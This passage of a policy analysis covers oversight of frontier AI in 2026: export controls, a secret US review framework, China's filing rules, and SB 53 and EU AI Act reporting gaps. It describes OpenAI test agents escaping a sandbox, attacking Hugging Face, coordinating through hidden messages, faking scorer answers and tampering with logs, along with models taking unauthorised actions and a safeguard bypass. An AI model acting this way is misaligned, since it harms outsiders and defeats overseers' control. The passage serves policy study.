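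After more testing by CAISI, OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Axios's *Scoop* (2026) cited a source who said the administration had given a green light, but a White House official said no such permission was "required or granted". Both accounts can be accurate. OpenAI didn't legally need permission, but few companies would have treated the administration's request as optional two weeks after it forced a competitor's product off the market. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control agency, testified that companies now know the agency has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the path in the executive order (S&P Global, 2026).

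### The August framework

Officials finished the framework by 1 August and described it to a group of companies three days later. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish it. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from unnamed sources. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Officials would find such a rule hard to apply equally.

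Nolan also reported that companies should submit models as close to launch as possible, and that their own employees would have limited access during the review. Limiting employee access could reduce a risk that most approval schemes ignore, which is that a company may use a dangerous model heavily before releasing it. But a review that starts just before launch comes too late to affect most of that internal use.

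Models with openly downloadable weights appear to be outside the framework, which also leaves out the Chinese open models that worry Washington most. Developers of open models avoid a review, but some fear that customers will prefer models that look government-approved. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a letter from more than 25 organisations on the left and right asking for the framework to be published. The White House had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of its preview, so the biggest companies could prepare for rules that their competitors hadn't read. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI …* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown.

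At the end of September, the administration added another voluntary measure, a joint commitment by six companies on independent audits and internal controls. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball described it as a continuation of self-regulation.

### The case that this is unlawful or arbitrary licensing

The legal objection concerns only the 12 June letter, because companies can lawfully agree to a request. Commerce relied on a law that lets it place interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a regulation about goods that foreign military intelligence might use. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why both uses were new:

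- Earlier rules had treated a model's weights as something a company could export. The letter treated the model itself that way.
- In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely, without receiving its code, was not an export. Under the letter, it was.
- The military-intelligence regulation concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia. The letter covered foreigners from everywhere.

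Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive set aside. Now that the controls have been withdrawn, a ruling may be harder to get, so the next company to receive such a letter may face the same uncertainty.

The restriction also went through little formal process. Four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick twelve questions in a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), including whether he had followed the statute's interagency and public notice process, whether other available models had the same capability, and what Anthropic would have to do to have the restriction lifted. Kessler later testified that there had been no interagency review and that none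 was required for this type of letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department sends such private letters fairly regularly, for example about chip exports to China, but had never sent one this broad.

Even if a court upheld the letter, officials could still treat companies arbitrarily. Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon, and nobody outside the government could check whether officials had held other companies to the same standard. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that an administration with unpublished criteria could hold back one company's model while letting through a competitor's, or give its political allies early access. The Center is a left-leaning policy institute, but Adam Thierer of R Street, which favours free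 markets, also called the arrangement "de facto" licensing. Neither critic has shown that officials favoured any company in this way.

Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds that the reversals weaken global governance. Companies and allied governments can't plan around a rule that is issued on a Friday evening and withdrawn within three weeks.

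### The case for early review

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using those abilities. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues that if users could easily get past the safeguards, the national security risk might be large enough to justify intervention in any other industry.

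Officials who learn of a bypass can't wait months for rule-making. They may not know at first whether it unlocks one minor ability or all of them, and a temporary stop is easier to reverse than a successful attack on a power grid. Even critics accept part of this argument. The Center for American Progress concedes the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process set out in statute. The two sides therefore disagree less about whether the government should have this power than about who may use it, on what evidence, and with what right of appeal.

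The general argument supports the June intervention better than the facts of the case do. Anthropic reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the government may have had secret evidence of something worse. But Kessler said only that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation, which the government has not published.

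An early review also avoids much of the disruption a late one causes. OpenAI's customers had to wait 13 days for a model they had never used, while Anthropic's lost one they had already built into their work. If the government is going to examine models at all, it should usually do so before people depend on them. A 30-day review is still long for this industry. For a company that releases a new model every three months, it takes up a third of the time that each model is its newest.

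### What happened to the British institute's access

Britain's AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Most of its staff are foreigners under American law, so the wording of the 12 June letter covered them as well as foreign customers. The exemption two weeks later went to named organisations, and Anthropic described those that regained access to Mythos 5 as American. On 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for its international partners.

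The interruption was short. AISI was running cyber tests on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July and later tested Astra, so there is no sign that the American regime has permanently excluded the institute.

AISI's position under the August framework is less clear. Axios reported that nobody outside the process knew whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner, and Conner raised the same question in October. Even if AISI qualifies, the order lets the US government have the model first. If a company allows six weeks between finishing a model and launching it, and the American review takes the full 30 days, the British testers would have 12 days, far less than the months they spent on OpenAI's biological safeguards.

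### Whether the reviews reduced harm

The clearest result of the American interventions is Anthropic's new filter. It almost always stops the technique that Amazon found, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic passes blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that could already find the same vulnerabilities. So the filter probably prevented very little harm from the reported technique, though it may help against related techniques that would have exposed more dangerous abilities.

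As a rough estimate, if 100 million people each lost ten cents' worth of use a day for 18 days, the suspension cost them $180 million. If a major cyberattack would cost $10 billion, the suspension would have had to lower the probability of one by at least 1.8 percentage points to be worthwhile. That is a lot to expect from blocking a technique that reveals information already available from other models, though expecting it might be reasonable if officials had feared a complete failure of the safeguards.

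OpenAI's limited preview could also have reduced harm by giving defenders a head start. The preview lasted 13 days, which was enough time for a partner that needed ten days to repair a flaw, but one that needed a month would still have been exposed at launch. A list of flaws that partners found and fixed before 9 July would show whether the head start helped, but neither OpenAI nor the government has published one.

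The reviews also seem to have focused on people misusing the models. Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had recently been through government scrutiny when AISI ran its July cyber tests. In those tests, Nolan reports, Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorised actions against outsiders and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. This shows that a model can satisfy reviewers worried about hackers and still have a dangerous tendency of its own, though the released products might not behave this way, because the tests were run with the usual safeguards off.

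Better evidence may not come soon. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) found in November that the federal testing centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The centre, now called CAISSI, belongs to the Commerce Department, but officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). If the testers publish nothing and answer to the people who decide on releases, outsiders can't tell a finding from a political preference. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues for relying on verifiable evidence instead of trust in institutions. The American reviews have so far produced hardly any evidence that the public can examine.

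### China's filing system

China's compulsory checks before release predate the voluntary ones in the United States. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect in August 2023, require a company to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities before it offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The measures don't apply to models that a company uses only internally or offers only abroad.

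*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical document from 2024, sets out what the company must test. It lists 31 risks, including content that threatens state power or violates "core socialist values", discrimination, breaches of business secrets and personal rights, and inaccurate answers. The company must have a bank of at least 2,000 questions and test the model on at least 1,000 of them. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. In separate tests, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

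These rules are far more specific than the American framework appears to be, and a company can tell whether it has passed. The limit on unnecessary refusals also directly addresses the second approval error, because a model that refused everything would fail. But a 90% pass rate allows 100 bad answers in 1,000, which is much more acceptable when the bad answers are embarrassing statements than when they are instructions for a weapon.

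According to the Cyberspace Administration of China, 302 services had completed the filing by the end of 2024, and 346 had by the following March. The authorities don't publish how many applicants failed, withdrew or changed their models to pass, so the count shows that the system lets many services through, but not how strict it is.

The filing system appears mainly to control what chatbots say, especially about politics. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials were questioning companies' models on politically sensitive subjects, and The Guardian found in January 2025 that DeepSeek's chatbot would not discuss the Tiananmen Square killings. Chinese companies would probably censor such answers even without the filing system, because other laws punish them for illegal content, so the system's own effect is hard to measure.

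There is less evidence that China's approval regime controls the dangers that worry frontier safety researchers. In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of clearly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting past safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China, and it tested a downloaded copy of the model without the filters that DeepSeek may add to its public service. But anyone who wants to misuse the model can download the same copy, and the Chinese filing covers only the public service.

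## Risks that arise before, outside and after approval

Approval usually covers a product that a company wants to offer to the public. China's filing rules exempt models that a company uses only internally, and the American reviews of summer 2026 covered models that companies were preparing to offer to customers. But the model that did most of the damage in that summer's best-known AI accident was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

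### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a prototype model of about the same size could hack. A small number of staff used the prototype for research. To see the models' full ability, OpenAI ran both as agents in an isolated test environment, without the filters and instructions that restrain its products. The agents escaped the environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) concluded that the prototype drove most of the attack and described several warnings that preceded it.

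| Date in 2026 | What happened | Which rule or approval applied |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team at OpenAI noticed agents reaching the internet without permission | Internal access rules. OpenAI describes no formal review |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to agents misusing an internal service during a hacking test | Incident response. On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
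| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the service, and shut it down | Incident response |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resumed after repairs | OpenAI doesn't name who approved the restart |
| 9 July | OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public | Preparedness Framework, plus testing by the US government |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | The prototype needed no release approval |
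| 20–25 July | OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, stopped the tests and shut down the prototype | Incident response |

The staff who answered the alert on 27 June correctly traced it to a hacking test. They may have let the test run because a hacking test is supposed to produce signs of hacking. Their decision is easy to criticise in hindsight, but OpenAI hasn't said how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. The restart on 7 July is harder to defend, because it came two days after OpenAI learned that agents had taken over part of its own infrastructure. OpenAI had fixed the flaws it knew about, but the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood that the agents were exchanging messages and helping each other.

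By the next day, agents were on the internet again. They eventually ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages, and that 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer, and discovered only on 20 July that it was itself responsible.

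OpenAI accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Nobody outside the company has examined why they didn't. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to study only the events of 7 to 13 July, so their review did not cover the warnings from May and June or the decision to let the test run.

### A model that nobody planned to release

OpenAI's written policy throughout was its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI hasn't published the prototype's tier, but its later statements about Astra imply that the tier was no higher than High, so the promise to halt development at Critical didn't apply. At High, the main test comes when OpenAI wants to release a model, and it didn't want to release this one.

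The government's checks missed it for the same reason. GPT-5.6 went to selected partners on 26 June, the day before the security alert, and to the public two days before the break-in. While officials were discussing who could safely use GPT-5.6, a model that would do more harm was already running on OpenAI's research network, and no one was required to consult them about that model.

The accident also happened in a test that ran without the instructions and software OpenAI uses as safeguards in its products. After the break-in, OpenAI repeated the hacking test with those safeguards on and found in early experiments that they could reduce attempts to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Customers were therefore getting a much better-behaved agent than the one inside the company. OpenAI couldn't have left the safeguards on, because a test of what a model can do at its worst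 has to remove them. But without them, preventing harm depended almost entirely on how well the test was isolated and on people's willingness to stop it.

### Whether California's law required a report

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The definition in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) has four parts:

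- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law sets the bar at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

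The Hugging Face attack injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion in known damage, so only the last part could apply. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, and that OpenAI therefore didn't have to report the attack.

The exclusion covers only evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI had designed this one to make models find and exploit software flaws. The agents were also deceptive. According to METR and Redwood, they had already found a way to fake the test's answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to get the automated scorer to accept those answers as genuine. They also tried to tamper with records of their own actions.

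OpenAI could reply that fooling an automated scorer is ordinary cheating. It found little evidence that the agents tried to thwart human reviewers, and none of the tampering it observed changed the logs given to its graders and monitors. It could also dispute that the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A court might accept either side's argument. But a company has only 15 days to decide whether to report, and when the decision depends on this much interpretation, it can usually find a defensible reason not to report.

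The gap did little damage in this case because OpenAI went public the day after it found out. The earlier warnings illustrate the problem better. In May and June, OpenAI knew of no outsiders the agents had harmed, so there was even less reason to think the law required a report, but a report then would have been far more useful than one in late July. KQED also points out that only OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed containment failures. Google DeepMind, Meta and the others may have had none, or may not have disclosed them.

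California's Office of Emergency Services must set up a confidential channel for large developers to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to Counsel Stack, a legal database. But these summaries can only include dangers the company has recognised, and OpenAI's leaders hadn't recognised this one.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers it strong but doesn't think the work is finished. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Trust but Verify*, a report on how to put the law into practice, that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They note that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, so a gap in California's definition could spread. Some states are using their general powers. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented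 the Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and that 15 states had earlier told the company to preserve its documents.

### Whether European law covers a model in testing

The EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents is broader, but it applies only once a developer places a model on the market, which never happened with the prototype. The Act also excludes research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market or enters service. Lawyers quoted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) think this puts the incident outside the Commission's authority.

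Before the incident, Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research argued in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025) that a company's internal use of a model can bring that model under the Act. The Act covers a provider that puts an AI system into service for its own use in the Union. Under one of the Act's recitals, which explain how to interpret it, a general-purpose model counts as being on the market when its provider builds it into such a system.

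Two exemptions then matter. The first covers AI that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads it narrowly, because the Act distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products. He borrows a test from EU chemicals law, which treats work with small quantities under controlled conditions as scientific research, but a pilot plant as product development. On that view, an AI that speeds up work on a company's next commercial model isn't exempt just because its users are researchers.

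The other exemption, for testing before a system enters service, is a bigger obstacle. Pistillo accepts that tests before internal deployment probably fall outside the Act. So even on his reading, the outcome depends on whether the prototype was already in service at OpenAI or still being tested, and it was arguably both. The work may also have taken place outside the Union. The recital that supports his reading also excludes models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product and don't affect people's rights. But according to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include some internal uses, so the Commission doesn't seem to regard internal use as automatically exempt.

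The testing exemption does not cover tests "in real world conditions". The Act means tests that someone deliberately runs outside the laboratory. It would be odd to describe the agents' escape that way, even though they reached the real world.

The Commission may have a stronger case over GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released two days before the break-in, although that model played a smaller part in the attack. Pistillo notes that once a model is covered, its developer must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the model's life, including development. If the July launch included Europe, the Commission could argue that OpenAI had failed to assess what GPT-5.6 Sol might do in a hacking test, whether or not the prototype was covered. OpenAI could answer that the version in the test ran with different settings and that the prototype did most of the harm.

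The Commission has moved slowly but steadily. It was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July, when Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's models had hacked three organisations during tests. It gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. Both companies volunteered documents, but the Commission's AI Office judged these insufficient and had sent both companies formal requests for information by mid-October. In its first requests to leading developers, the office asked, among other things, whether they run models in environments the models can't break out of.

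The formal investigations the Commission was planning in early December could slip to January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. People familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the research exemption. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, so if it opens proceedings, OpenAI and Anthropic will have good reason to contest the Act's scope.

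### The case for checking models earlier

METR and Apollo Research had both warned about this gap in 2025. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that thieves could steal an unreleased model, employees could misuse it, and the model might act harmfully on its own. A check just before release comes too late for all of these. Pistillo notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release.

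Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), were most worried about companies using their best models to build better ones. If those models speed up AI research, a company's internal models could pull far ahead of its public ones without the public or the government knowing. They wanted safety frameworks to cover internal deployment, with rules on who may use a new model, for what purpose and with what access. Apollo would probably gain work from such rules, but that doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

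The Hugging Face incident supports the general claim that a model can do serious harm before release. It supports the specific proposals less well, because the agents broke out during tests, and a rule that forbade internal use until a model had passed its tests would still have allowed those tests. For dangerous tests, someone therefore has to approve the test environment as well as the model. That person could ask whether outsiders have tried to break out of it, who can stop the run, and whether the tasks are possible. The last question matters because OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, and that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

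Earlier checks also take more expert time, because a company makes many internal versions for each one it releases. If it makes 40 and a proper review takes ten working days, reviewing them all takes 400 working days instead of ten. A company can sensibly sort the versions first and fully review only those that combine strong abilities with access to tools or networks. But this sorting will put some dangerous versions in too low a tier, for the same reasons that tiers go wrong elsewhere.

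An early result can also go out of date within one training run, because the model's behavior can worsen as training continues. OpenAI reviewed a run that had helped produce the prototype and found that the model probed its environment for forbidden tools more often as training went on. Training had sometimes rewarded this.

Earlier checks also delay useful work, including safety work. On 18 August, many of OpenAI's Astra training and evaluation jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems. Safety and alignment research had also stopped, though OpenAI moved it first.

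### Monitoring with a duty to stop

A model changes during training, so a company also needs to watch it continuously. OpenAI used to focus its monitoring on internal coding agents and the largest training runs, which it thought were the riskiest work. Its new system also covers tests like the one the agents escaped from.

On 27 June, staff knew that the alarm was real and let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new 30-minute rule for the most serious alerts, they would have to pause the test unless they could show that the alarm was false. The rule applies only if the system classes an alert as a likely breach of a critical security boundary, so somebody still has to set that threshold well.

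OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and staff then have 30 minutes to check it, so an agent might have an hour before anyone stops it. In July, the agents took just under 13 hours to go from running commands on one Hugging Face server to having administrator access across several groups of servers. A one-hour response would have been fast enough then, but may not be for a more capable model. OpenAI is working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers the alert.

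OpenAI calculates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging, but OpenAI built the system after studying this attack, and the next attack may look different. The system also relies partly on reading a model's reasoning, and Fortune (2026) reports that part of Astra's reasoning isn't in natural language.

OpenAI's safety monitoring adds roughly 20% to computing costs, so a competitor that skipped it could run roughly 20% more of the same work for the same money. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI hasn't disclosed what share of its total computing power it monitors, so outsiders can't work out the full cost or how much work is unmonitored.

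### Waiting periods

Anthropic is trying a different kind of check, a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research, meaning work on making AI more powerful. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the wait in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), and the company describes it as an experiment. The wait addresses the danger that worried Stix and colleagues, because a new model can't immediately help build the next one.

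A waiting period only delays the company unless people use or test the new model during it. Suppose staff give the model 20,000 tasks a day from other work for two weeks, and a reliable monitor finds no serious misconduct. By the rule of three, those 280,000 clean tasks would put the rate of serious misconduct on similar tasks below about 11 in a million.

Two weeks is also short for the kind of problem OpenAI had. About 46 days passed between the first warning in May and the break-in at Hugging Face, and the alert that staff investigated came on day 32. In the same essay, Amodei proposed legislation that would require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a much stronger model helps build its successor. The law would also require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training.

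A longer wait would give evaluators time for slower tests and a better chance of noticing a pattern. But neither a shorter nor a longer wait would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, because the agents did the damage while OpenAI was testing them, and a company should be testing during the wait.

The burden of waiting depends on how fast the industry moves. For a company that finishes a new model every three months, 14 days is about 15% of the cycle. A 90-day wait would take up nearly all of it, so each model could start helping with research only when its successor was almost ready. A company that waited that long alone would be at a large disadvantage, which is a good reason for Amodei to want a law that binds everyone. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Large companies can afford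 evaluators and idle models more easily than small ones can, though a rule for much stronger models would mostly affect companies at the frontier.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, modelled the effect in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026). Its median estimate was that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. The effect can be this small because Anthropic's smaller-scale research and everyone else's work continue during the delay.

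The estimate is a forecast from a model, so the exact number deserves little weight, but it suggests that a six-week delay gives the world much less than six more weeks to prepare. The delay could still be useful because its stated purpose was to improve security and alignment, and six weeks of work on those might matter much more than the two or three days. Anthropic could help outsiders judge this by publishing what it fixed before training began.

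### When an approved system changes

Risks can also arise after approval, when a system changes. A new tool, a higher refund limit or an update to the underlying model can each make the retailer's refund agent different from the one the director approved.

Changes caused by the agent's memory are harder to notice, because no one at the retailer has to make them. Suppose the agent keeps notes to treat returning customers consistently. A customer claims that the head office has approved refunds without receipts, and the agent writes this down. A week later it finds the note and applies it to every customer. A check that compares the agent's instructions, tools, permissions and model with the approved versions would find nothing wrong, because none of them has changed.

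OpenAI's agents began leaving messages for each other in May, and later agents found and used them. Staff deleted the messages and rebuilt the service in July, but agents that had trained while the message board existed soon found a new way to create one. An approval for an agent with memory should therefore state what the agent may write down, who can read it and how long it lasts. The retailer should test the agent with a month of real notes as well as with an empty memory.

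Reviewing every change from scratch would be safe but very slow. As a compromise, a law passed in December 2022 lets medical device manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan to the FDA along with a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes described in it without applying again.

The FDA's guidance for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), recommends that manufacturers describe the specific changes they expect to make. For each change, they should set out a protocol covering the data they will use, how they will retrain the software, what results the new version must achieve and how they will deliver the update. They should also assess the changes' benefits and risks, including how the changes might affect one another.

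Suppose a company sells software that detects signs of stroke in scans from two makes of scanner. Its plan might allow the company to add a third make if the software finds at least 92% of strokes in 1,000 new scans and gets no worse on the other two. If the software finds only 89%, the company can't release the update under the plan. If the company wants the software to detect tumours as well, it must go back to the FDA, because that is a new use.

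This is stricter than promising to review "major changes", because the company and the regulator agree on the test before either knows the result. The retailer could also set a test in advance for updates to its agent's model. For example, engineers could install an update without the director's signature if the updated agent gets at most 50 of 2,000 old requests wrong. An agent with the usual 2% error rate would pass about 95% of the time, while one whose rate had risen to 3% would fail about 90% of the time.

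The retailer should compare each new version with the one the director approved, not just with the previous one. If the rule allows each update to be half a percentage point worse than the last, six permitted updates could raise the error rate from 2% to 5%.

Such plans work best for changes that a company can foresee, control and measure. Nobody could have written a sensible plan in April for the message board that agents invented in May. A new version of a general-purpose model may make the retailer's agent better at arithmetic, but also more easily swayed by flattery and different in how it uses its tools. The retailer's 2,000 old requests would test the arithmetic well but the other two changes badly. The retailer may not know when its supplier changes the model, so it should ask for a fixed version and advance notice of updates.

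### Waymo on the freeway

Some faults appear only after a system has been in use for a long time. Waymo's driverless cars have one of the largest safety records of any autonomous AI system. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, which found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

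Yet on 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody had crashed or been hurt, and paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. By the end of the month, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

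The good record and the restriction are compatible, because an average over millions of miles can hide a serious weakness in a rare situation. Suppose that 0.1% of the miles pass through construction closures, where the cars are 20 times as likely as human drivers to have an injury crash, and that the cars have 82% fewer such crashes than humans everywhere else. Overall, they would still have 80% fewer. An official who looked only at that total would barely notice a problem that a police officer at a closure would see at once.

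California's response was also proportionate, because it barred the cars only from the setting where they had gone wrong. Taking every Waymo off the road could have led to more deaths, if the company's figures are roughly right and its passengers had gone back to human drivers. It's too early to know whether the restriction prevented any injuries, and it may be hard to tell even later because the incidents had caused none.

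Regulators would find it hard to supervise frontier models the way the state supervised Waymo. Waymo's cars made their mistakes on a public road in front of the highway patrol, and the state could restrict them before anyone was hurt. OpenAI's agents made their first mistakes on a private network, where only OpenAI's staff could see them, and the first outsider to find out was the company the agents attacked.
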